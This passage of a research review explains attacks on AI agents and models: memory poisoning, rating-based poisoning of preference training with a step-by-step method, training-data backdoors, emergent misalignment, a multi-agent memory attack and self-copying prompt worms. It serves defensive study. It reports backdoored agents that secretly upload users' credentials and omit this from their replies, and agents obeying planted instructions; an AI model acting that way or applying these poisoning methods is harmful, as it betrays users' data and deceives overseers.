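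The pattern changed after tuning: with Letta, the agent obeyed the text in 25.8% of the tasks where it first read the text, but in 64.1% of the later tasks that loaded it from memory. Attackers can evidently write text that works much better from memory than on first reading. Part of this gap comes from the method, however, because the researchers selected the text for its effect on later tasks.

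The lack of a command is a weaker argument for treating the problems as separate, because a false fact on a page can also mislead an agent without memory. Storage changes how much information the agent has about the fact's origin. In the first session, a tool tag shows that the text came from outside, but in the Bedrock demonstration that information was gone by the time the text returned in the system instructions.

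Huang and colleagues tested a defence that added a reminder before and after each of the user's requests. The reminder told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's consent, and to ask for confirmation before disclosing information because of a stored rule. In the calendar tests with the reminder, Claude Code saved 2.2% of the rules planted in images, down from 65.6%, but still saved 84.4% of those in plain text, down from 96.7%. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder had no effect on Claude Code, which leaked information in 96.7% of later sessions with or without it. The agent probably took the stored rule for the user's own standing request.

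Both attacks therefore have largely the same cause, but preventing ordinary prompt injection would not be enough. A model that never obeyed instructions in a web page could still reasonably save the advice in the false guide to the office network as information, because the guide gives no instructions to the model. If the model did not record the source, a later session would present that advice as office policy.

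## How user feedback and training data plant harmful behaviour

A planted memory usually affects one account, but behaviour trained into a model's weights affects all of its users. User ratings are one way to plant such behaviour. When someone rates a chatbot's answer with a thumbs up or down, the provider can save the prompt, answer and rating as one record, then mix many of these records with other data and use preference training to update the model.

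OpenAI has confirmed that ratings can change a product in this way. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. This is clearer evidence of learning from users than anything Microsoft released about Tay. But those users were presumably honest, and the result was a general change in tone. Planting a particular false answer is harder, because users can rate the model's answers but can't write them.

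### Getting the model to write the falsehood

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around this restriction. Their attacker controls only prompts and ratings:

1. The attacker writes a prompt that contains a true answer and a false answer to some question, and asks the model to choose between them at random.
2. The model repeats one of the two.
3. The attacker gives a thumbs up if the answer is false and a thumbs down if it is true.
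4. The provider includes these records in its next round of preference training.
5. Another user asks the question in the ordinary way, and the updated model is more likely to give the false answer.

One false claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. No such animal exists, which made it easier to see what the model had learned from the attack.

The models chose randomly enough for the method to work. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. At these rates, an attacker would need about 300 to 470 attempts to collect 200 false answers, which one determined person could manage.

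A thumbs up normally means that an answer suited the user who gave it. Preference training uses that rating as evidence of how the model should answer everyone, so a user can influence the answers other people get without having the authority to do so.

### Why the model must be undecided

It would be simpler to order the model to state the false sentence and then reward it, but this would teach the model very little. The reason lies in how preference training responds to a rating. Hillel and colleagues mainly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a thumbs up or down for each answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, KTO tries to minimise

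1 − σ(fβ(r − z)), where r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The model in training gives answer y with probability π(y|x), and a copy saved before training gives it with probability π₀(y|x). These probabilities are equal at the start, so r is zero, and r grows as the model in training becomes more likely to give the answer. z measures how far the model's answers in general have moved from the saved copy's, β sets how sharply the formula responds, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. After a thumbs up, training reduces the formula's result by raising r, which makes the answer more likely.

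Now suppose that only two answers are possible and that the model gives the false one with probability p. The push from one thumbs up is proportional to 1 − p, because a model that already gives an answer almost every time has little left to change. (If u is the difference between the two answers' scores, so that p = σ(u), then the slope of log p is 1 − p.) The attacker can reward the false answer only when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

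p(1 − p).

If p is the probability that the model gives the false answer, p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If the attacker orders the model to repeat the falsehood and it complies 99% of the time, the value is about 0.01, which is 25 times smaller. A plain question also fails, because the model almost never gives the false answer and the attacker has almost nothing to reward. Asking for a random choice brings p close to 0.5.

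Later users will ask the question without supplying two answers to choose from, so the effect of the training has to carry over to the question alone. The attacker can make this more likely by adding the question to the end of the prompt. Training then makes the false answer more likely in a context that includes the question, and the same weights process the question when it appears alone. In multiple-choice tests on invented creatures, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51% when the attacker's prompts contained only the two answers, and to 65% when they also contained the question.

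### What ratings alone achieved

Hillel and colleagues first estimated an upper limit by assuming the attacker could write directly into the training data. They used 2,000 examples, of which 10% paired a plain question with a false answer marked as good. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore teach false facts as well as tone, but an ordinary user doesn't have this access.

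Ratings alone had weaker effects, which varied with the lesson. The table shows them for the same mixture of 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000.

| False lesson | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | rose from 5% to 51–65% | model kept its original answer |
| False financial news | rose from 34% to 81% | model kept its original answer |
| Insecure code | rose to 53% | 60% |

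A multiple-choice question supplies the false answer, so the model only has to select it. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, and on those the attack failed for the animal and the news even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time, but an attacker is unlikely to supply half of a large provider's ratings.

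The insecure code is more worrying. Training taught the models to write code that switches off the check that a program has reached the genuine website, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. A programmer might not notice, since the program still runs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the training worked in open-ended answers because the models could already write such code, so it only had to make an existing behaviour more common.

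The researchers trained only models with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models. They used GPT-5 only to test the random choice. They put together the feedback records themselves and did not attack a live service. The effect was much smaller with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The paper calls the DPO results comparable to those for KTO, but it reports only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

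The attack barely changed the model's results on ordinary quality checks. Even when the attacker had direct access to the data, which had the strongest effect, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A provider that relied on such tests before a release would not notice the attack.

### Earlier attacks on training data

Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker could write training examples. Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked the stage at which a model learns from sample requests and good responses. About 100 poisoned samples were enough to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. The phrase is a trigger that sets off the planted behaviour, and a behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears is called a backdoor.

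Yan and colleagues (2023) used a whole topic as the trigger. In their attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, whenever the topic comes up, the model responds as if someone had added a secret instruction to the user's prompt. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the training set, they raised the share of negative responses to questions about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. The user's prompt contains no injected command, so a filter that searches prompts for such commands can't detect the attack.

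Rando and Tramèr (2023) carried out the attack through human feedback. Their attacker is someone a developer employs to compare answers, who teaches the model to comply with any harmful request that contains a secret word. They found this general backdoor much harder to plant than earlier ones. It mainly helps whoever knows the word, so it resembles a jailbreak more than an attack on other users.

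Peng and colleagues, who tricked text-to-SQL systems into copying database code, also tested poisoned training data. They trained four open-source models on data that paired certain complete sentences with harmful database commands. All four models produced the planted commands every time they received those sentences, and they still did well on a standard test. But the models had seen these exact sentences in training, so the 100% success rate is evidence that they memorised the pairs, not that they generalised from them. The researchers assumed that the attackers were insiders at the company supplying the model.

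An insider can also publish the finished model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that worked normally until the system date reached 2026. In at least 99.6% of triggered requests, the agents then uploaded the user's login credentials while doing the requested task, and their replies never mentioned it. The models learned to describe only the legitimate work, without being rewarded for hiding the upload, because the researchers had inserted the upload into ordinary conversations and left the replies that followed unchanged.

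### The number of poisoned examples and their share

A few hundred dishonest records are a tiny share of the data a large provider collects. This dilution protects users only if an attack needs a certain share of the data. If it needs a fixed number of examples, a bigger dataset doesn't protect users and gives attackers more places to insert them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested data poisoning in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250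 of these documents, but 100 were not enough.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The share differed more than 20-fold, but the outcome was much the same. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. When they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

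The feedback attack also worked when 100 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all shift the model in the same direction, and ordinary ratings on other subjects don't counteract them. If so, a few honest ratings of answers to the same question would help a provider more than thousands about something else.

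Later tests suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed varies widely with the planted behaviour and the model. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that it took about 50 examples to make models agree to harmful requests, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five examples gave a 96% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model but only 25% on a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

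Teaching a model to steal credentials took more examples. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 training runs in which they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The clean examples taught the model when to keep the behaviour hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

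Unlike Souly and colleagues' study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, in this case an agent that runs commands on a computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 documents, to associate file paths containing a certain company's name with a command to download and run an attacker's program. All the later training was clean. When a request mentioned such a path, a 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in 51% of single attempts. For 92.7% of requests, it did so at least once in 32 attempts.

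The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. Fake conversations that showed an assistant obeying the rule reached only 3.2% on the 32-attempt measure. Hu and colleagues think the prose taught the model something like a fact, which clean training on conversations did not correct. A filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the prose documents.

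With 250 documents, however, none of the models that Hu and colleagues tested produced the command. Results also varied between models when the number of documents was fixed. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of requests in models of three increasing sizes, again with 32 attempts allowed. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the variation. Still, the fact that 250 documents were enough to plant gibberish does not mean they are enough to plant every behaviour.

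The poisoned share of the training data matters more when the poison has no trigger and just makes the model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a portion of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. This damage was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and a is a constant that depends on the model and the length of training. Diluting this kind of poison therefore helps. For example, if a were 1, halving the share would halve the damage.

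Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other names they tested.

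The researchers' explanation is that the name always appears with the number task in the poisoned lists, so training on those lists alone cannot separate the two and tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the hidden preference for German, so adding them makes the name the better predictor of German. A provider that tested a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

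### Getting poison into the collection

An outsider still has to get the material into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a public web page has a 0.13% chance of getting through collection and filtering into a training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 192,000 comments (250 / 0.0013). The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes this as feasible with automated posting. Posting that many comments is far more work than submitting a few hundred ratings, but it doesn't require an account with the provider.

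Developers who compare datasets by test score may also choose a poisoned one because it appears useful. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built datasets that raised models' scores on a public test while planting a backdoor. This worked in all 30 combinations of task, model and method that they tried. With 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded in at least 82% of triggered cases.

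### Finding the dishonest users

Meta's BlenderBot 3 was a publicly released chatbot meant to learn from conversation. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had paid reviewers assess messages that users sent to it. The reviewers judged 31% of the messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, so about 13% of all messages were unsuitable as examples of how to talk. These figures cover only what users sent, and do not show that BlenderBot 3 learned to repeat it.

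Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to test defences. It measures how well a classifier learns to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones when some users deliberately mislabel its training data. Each training set had 200 messages from simulated users, who each supplied about ten and labelled them as safe or unsafe. In the main test, half the users were helpers, who labelled their messages correctly, and half were trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels. The classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%.

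The best filter in that test compared users with a model trained on other people's labels, in four steps:

1. It divides the messages into groups, trains a model on all but one group, and predicts the labels in the group left out. It repeats this until every message has a prediction.
2. It removes every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
3. It removes individual messages from the remaining users where the label and the prediction disagree.
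4. It trains the final classifier on what is left.

This reduced the error rate to 12%. Judging messages one at a time gave 19%, and only removing users entirely gave 23%. Trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, so a user's record helps to identify them. But these trolls also labelled some messages correctly, so removing everything they wrote discarded good examples.

The table compares this test with two others in which half the users were trolls. The last column shows the error rate if the researchers used the correct labels to remove exactly the mislabelled messages.

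| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reversed 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Sent only unsafe text that was hard to recognise, all marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

In the last case, the filter made the classifier worse. The next example shows how a trust score works and how such trolls can reverse it.

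### A trust score, worked through

Another of Ju and colleagues' filters gives each message a score that combines the label on that message with the user's record:

score = αf + (1 − α)g.

The value f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label. If the model gives a message a 40% probability of being unsafe and the user marks it safe, f is 0.6. The value g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets how much weight the current message gets. The filter removes messages that score below a chosen threshold.

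Let α and the threshold both be 0.5, and suppose that f is 0.6 for the current message. On its own, the message would pass. But if the user's other three messages have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then g is 0.2 and the score is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4,

so the filter removes the message. If a different user had sent the same message and had an average of 0.8 on the others, the score would be 0.7 and the message would stay.

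Now suppose trolls have filled the data with disguised insults marked safe, and the model trained on them gives each one only a 20% chance of being unsafe. A troll who marks ten of these insults safe gets 0.8 on every one, so the score is also 0.8 and the filter keeps all ten labels. A helper who correctly marks a similar insult unsafe gets 0.2 for it. Even if the helper averages 0.7 elsewhere, the score is 0.45 and the filter removes the correct label.

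SafetyMix made this reversal likely. Trolls supplied half of the messages, about 100, all of them hard-to-recognise unsafe text marked safe, and no helper supplied similar text with the right label. About 10% of the messages in the original collection were unsafe, so the helpers would have contributed only about ten messages correctly marked unsafe, all easier to recognise. The filter that judged messages one at a time found 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it removed were correctly labelled.

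Losing good examples can't be the only cause, because the filter that removed whole users deleted only trolls' messages in this test, and the error rate still rose to 38%. Another possible cause is the separate set of 24 messages that the researchers used to decide when to stop training. It came from the same mixture of users, so it probably held only one or two correctly labelled unsafe messages, and the method used the misled model to clean this set too. Ju and colleagues say only that the hard text and the one-sided labels may both have contributed.

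In a test on 527 real BlenderBot 3 messages from 81 conversations, a version of the trust score identified poor messages more accurately than judging each message separately. The score relied on an existing safety classifier that these users had not trained and so could not have corrupted. A provider could do the same by judging new feedback with a model that has never been trained on public feedback.

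### Several opinions on the same answer

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes asking several users to label each message. A statistical method called latent class analysis then estimates each user's labelling habits from the pattern of agreement. Once the method has identified the users who are almost always wrong, their labels are as informative as those of users who are almost always right. In the experiments, 50 simulated users labelled 200 messages between them, with five labels for each message. Even when 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy.

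The method assumes that the larger group of messages is the safe one. It performed poorly when most users labelled at random, because there was little agreement among the labels for it to use. It also needs about 20 labels from each user and may require people to read parts of strangers' conversations. Ilagan argues that a coordinated majority would defeat the SafetyMix filters, but did not have the computing resources to test this.

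Assigning messages at random would make it harder for trolls to attack using only disguised insults, because they could no longer choose which messages they label. The calculation also has to leave out anyone who gives every message the same label. This would exclude trolls who mark everything safe, at least until they learned to mark a few messages unsafe, but it would also exclude some honest users. If 10% of messages are unsafe, a user who labels 20 messages correctly has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of having seen only safe ones.

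Neither defence has been tested against the random-choice attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. Every message in SafetyMix has a correct label, and the trolls give the wrong one. In the random-choice attack, however, the prompt asks for one of two sentences, so an honest second reviewer might also approve the false one because the model did what the prompt asked.

A provider could ignore ratings on answers whose wording came from the prompt, though this would also discard honest ratings on tasks such as correcting a supplied paragraph. It could limit how many ratings each account contributes, but an attacker could open more accounts. Reading the records for signs of harm can also fail. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive such checks, and no reader could have spotted the German lesson in Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers.

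### What providers disclose

Providers have published more about whether they train on users' conversations than about how they detect dishonest ones. OpenAI offers the training setting described earlier. In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to choose whether it may train on their chats, and said it filters or obscures sensitive data. That protects privacy but does not defend against people who submit misleading ratings.

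Hillel and colleagues told major providers about their attack. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have private safeguards they could not evaluate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a few hundred coordinated ratings would reach a current model's training data, or how much weight they would have.

According to OpenAI, automated tests of the GPT-4o update looked good before its release and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway. Those checks failed to stop a change in tone that affected conversations on every subject, and a false answer to one rare question would be much harder to notice.

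## How far a planted behaviour spreads

A false answer to one rare question harms only the people who ask that question. A planted behaviour does more damage if it affects other questions, reaches other users or passes from one agent to another. Each kind of spread has different mechanisms, so an attack can, for example, affect many questions but reach few users.

### From one question to others

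Voxelurn's rules apply to new commands because they contain gaps for other words, and training can carry a false answer from rated prompts to plain questions. Saved text reaches new questions mainly through search. An agent with a large memory usually loads only the entries that best match the current request. To find them, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts on similar subjects. The software then compares the lists, often by cosine similarity:

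similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers.

Suppose three numbers measure how much a text concerns payments, travel and meetings (the values here are invented). An attacker could plant a narrow entry with a false account number for one supplier, scored (1, 0, 0), or a broad entry with an instruction to report every payment, trip and meeting to an outside address, scored (1, 1, 1).

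| Later request | Narrow entry | Broad entry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay the March invoice (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Book a flight to Rome (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Move Tuesday's meeting (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.58 |

If the software loads every entry that scores at least 0.5, it loads the narrow entry only for the payment and the broad entry for all three requests. But an entry spread evenly over n unrelated subjects scores only 1/√n on each. With five subjects the score falls to 0.45, so the software doesn't load the entry for any of them. Many systems instead load a fixed number of the best matches, so a broad entry has to outscore the user's genuine notes.

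In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) measured how often a search retrieves a planted email when it competes with ordinary ones. They built an email assistant that searches a user's old messages before writing a new one, and planted a malicious email among 100 real ones from a single employee of the energy company Enron. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it included the planted email 77.1% of the time if the email opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with general greetings. An average email would have been included 70% of the time, so even the best opening gave only a slight advantage.

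Even when the software loads a planted entry, the agent may not obey it, as the tests of memory systems showed.

### When a narrow lesson changes a model's general conduct

Training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the experiment in which Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how far the behaviour spread, because the researchers didn't choose those 48 questions based on their results.

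The most informative control used the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone didn't cause it. One explanation is that training examples are evidence about their author, and the model takes on the likely author's character in all its answers. Insecure code given to an unsuspecting user probably comes from someone malicious, but insecure code written for a security class doesn't. Another explanation is that training happens to change internal features that affect both the narrow task and unrelated behaviour.

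*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern in the model's hidden states that existed before the narrow training. Suppressing the pattern during training prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to a copy that hadn't had the narrow training caused broad misalignment. The training evidently drew on something already in the model, although this alone doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

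Lessons other than insecure code also spread. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varied between questions, and that a model's hidden states on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. Two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can also misbehave in different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which scores eight harmful behaviours separately.

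In all these experiments, the researchers chose the training set and ran the training themselves, so none was an injection by an outsider. The rating attack by Hillel and colleagues taught models to write insecure code, but it mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, a far weaker dose than 6,000 insecure examples. The experiments on emergent misalignment don't show that such a mixture would corrupt a model's answers on other subjects.

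### Whether examples in the prompt are enough

An outsider who can't train a model may still be able to put text in its prompt. Afonin and colleagues had reported that harmful examples in a prompt could cause broad misalignment without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined when this happens. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports in two forms. One was a set of questions with an assistant's answers, with a space left for the next answer. The other presented the same answers as documents to consult.

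On 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime, Gemini gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the financial examples and 1.1% after the financial documents. The rates were 31.4% after the sports examples and 1.4% after the sports documents. In one answer, Gemini advised a lonely person who had moved abroad that they should cut off their existing social support.

The documents caused broad misalignment only when the prompt also told the model to continue their style and way of making decisions. In one test with financial advice, adding this instruction raised the share of misaligned responses from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction had no such effect when attached to safe advice of equal length, so the harmful content was also necessary.

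The behaviour also spread only in susceptible models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Grok 4.1, when told to continue the pattern, gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice appeared in its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time if a tool had returned it. Gemini imitated the advice from either source.

The researchers also let Gemini retrieve documents from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. With the instruction to continue, it gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of questions about finance and 54.5% about sports. On the full set of broader questions, only 4.5% of its answers were misaligned with the financial documents, which was not significantly different from the result without the instruction. The main danger when an agent retrieves a bad document is therefore a bad answer on that document's subject. The effect lasts only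 while the text is in the prompt, so it ends with the conversation unless the agent saves the text.

### From one user to many

How many people one successful attack reaches depends on where the product stores the lesson. The expected number harmed is roughly N × a × s, where N is the number of people who share the stored lesson, a is the fraction of them who make a relevant request, and s is the chance that the agent then acts on the lesson. The following figures are illustrative and assume s = 0.5.

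| Where the lesson is | People sharing it | Fraction who ask | Expected number harmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One user's private memory | 1 | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| A team's shared memory | 40 | 50% | 10 |
| Model weights, common question | 1,000,000 | 1% | 5,000 |
| Model weights, rare question | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 5 |

A behaviour planted in a model's weights can reach far more people than one planted anywhere else, but if it affects only the answer to a rare question, it can harm fewer people than one planted in the memory of a small team's assistant. An attacker who wants to deceive a particular company may do better to target the company's own assistant than a public model.

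A memory designed to be private to each user can still mix users' entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that traced leaks between users to a search over a shared pool of entries, which returned one user's entries to another. That research concerned confidential information, but the same fault would also return a planted entry to other users.

Other designs share memory deliberately, so that one user's agent can benefit from what another's has learned. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), shares reusable experience but keeps personal preferences separate. This protects users from one another's preferences, but it might not stop an attacker who words a false claim as a general lesson about how to do a task. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes another shared memory, which records where each lesson came from.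 The paper says that real use would require defences against people who write misleading lessons on purpose, but the study did not test such defences.

### An insider in a team of agents

Teams of agents can also share a memory of past work. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested an attack called MIMPA on teams of three agents that debate a question for two rounds and then vote. One agent is malicious. Ahn and Chang call it an insider because it is a regular member of the team, but it can't write to the memory directly and has no authority over the team's later answers.

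The attacker knows a future question and wants the team to give a particular wrong answer. It proceeds as follows:

1. It picks up to three earlier questions on similar subjects, so that the memory is likely to retrieve them later.
2. It helps the team answer these correctly, but adds a false "correction" to its own response. The correction describes the future question and applies only to questions that match the description.
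3. The team gets the right answer, so the system saves the whole discussion as a success.
4. When the future question arrives, the system retrieves the discussion and shows it to every agent.
5. The attacker points out that the correction applies.

Ahn and Chang ran 100 target questions from each of three multiple-choice tests with GPT-5.4 nano. The basic memory saved complete records of successful discussions. G-Memory, an existing system, organised past discussions and selected from them more carefully. The percentages show how often the attack changed an answer that the team would otherwise have got right.

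| Memory and type of question | False claim in the debate only | Planted record, attacker absent | Planted record, attacker present |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic, reasoning | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Basic, common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Basic, medicine | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory, reasoning | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| G-Memory, common misconceptions | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
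| G-Memory, medicine | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

In five of the six rows, the planted record worked better with no attacker present than an attacker arguing for the same claim in the debate. In one medical case, the agents rejected the direct claim about which drug a patient with heart disease should avoid. When the claim came from the team's memory, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but still followed the record. Every statement in the original discussion had gained credibility because the discussion's final answer was correct.

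The misconceptions test had only two options per question, so any change from right to wrong counted as a success. That makes its figures the least reliable measure of whether the team believed the specific lie. The attack did worst on reasoning questions, where the other agents could work out the answer. G-Memory weakened the attack mainly by retrieving the planted record in only 51% to 58% of the cases where it was stored, compared with at least 87% for the basic memory. A separate agent that reviewed the discussions for suspicious behaviour cut the attack's success rate with the basic memory from 79.5% to 45.8% on misconceptions, but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on medicine, because medical claims are hard to check from a transcript.

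MIMPA reaches every agent in the team but, by design, affects only one question. The attacker limits the correction so that it doesn't spoil the earlier answers, since a failed discussion would never enter the basic memory. The attacker must also know the target question in advance. The basic memory also relied on knowing which answers were correct before anything was saved, which few working teams could know so reliably.

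A shared prompt can carry an injection between agents even without a shared memory. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a robot team in which one call to the model chose every robot's actions. An injection in one robot's observations affected the second robot in 60% of runs in one experiment and 100% in another. Giving each robot its own model call stopped this spread, though an injection in a robot's own observations could still affect it. Each condition had only five runs.

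### Prompts that copy themselves

In the team's case, the software distributes the planted text. A self-replicating prompt makes the agent distribute it instead, because it contains an instruction to copy the prompt into what the agent writes. Cohen and colleagues named the first such attack on email assistants Morris II, after an early internet worm. A malicious email enters the recipient's searchable mailbox. When the recipient later asks for help with another message, the assistant may retrieve the email, copy its instructions into the draft and add private details from other emails. If the user sends the draft, the next recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle can repeat.

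When the assistant loaded 20 emails as context, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both the copied prompt and private information. Cohen and colleagues therefore expected the worm to reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. That rate depends heavily on mailbox size. Each mailbox in the study held 101 emails, so an assistant loading 20 would include an average message about 20% of the time. With 10,000 emails, it would include an average message only 0.2% of the time, and the attacker's email would have to match the user's requests much more closely.

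Once the assistant had loaded the email, it copied the prompt reliably. In a chain of 20 simulated employees using Gemini 1.5 Flash, more than 90% of outputs still contained the prompt and private data up to the 11th employee. By the 20th, between 40% and 80% did, depending on how many emails the assistant loaded. The models tested date from 2024, but researchers have since demonstrated similar attacks on newer agents.

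In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, the personal assistant that also appeared in the memory tests. Another agent sends a message persuading the victim to edit a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The new text makes the victim run a harmful command at each start and pass the attack on in shared chats. The full cycle succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. These rates allow the attacking agent up to three attempts. With Kimi-K2.5, the first attempt alone succeeded 22% of the time.

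In all 90 further trials, the text was still in the file after five restarts. Some agents refused the harmful command but still passed the message on, so blocking the damage on one computer would not necessarily have protected the next one.

Assistants can infect one another without communicating directly. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each user has a separate assistant with a private memory, and the users exchange ordinary documents. A poisoned report tells an assistant to remember an instruction and to send every document it later writes through the attacker's web service, which inserts a fresh copy of the full attack. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, so these figures apply to a well-prepared attacker.

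Some agents can continue the chain without a user's request because they reread certain files on a schedule to check for unfinished work. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, targeted these files. Their attack passed through three agents on different software platforms without being adapted to each one. They withheld the platforms' names and detailed success rates while the developers prepared fixes, so their results can't be compared closely with the others.

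### Why some copies die out

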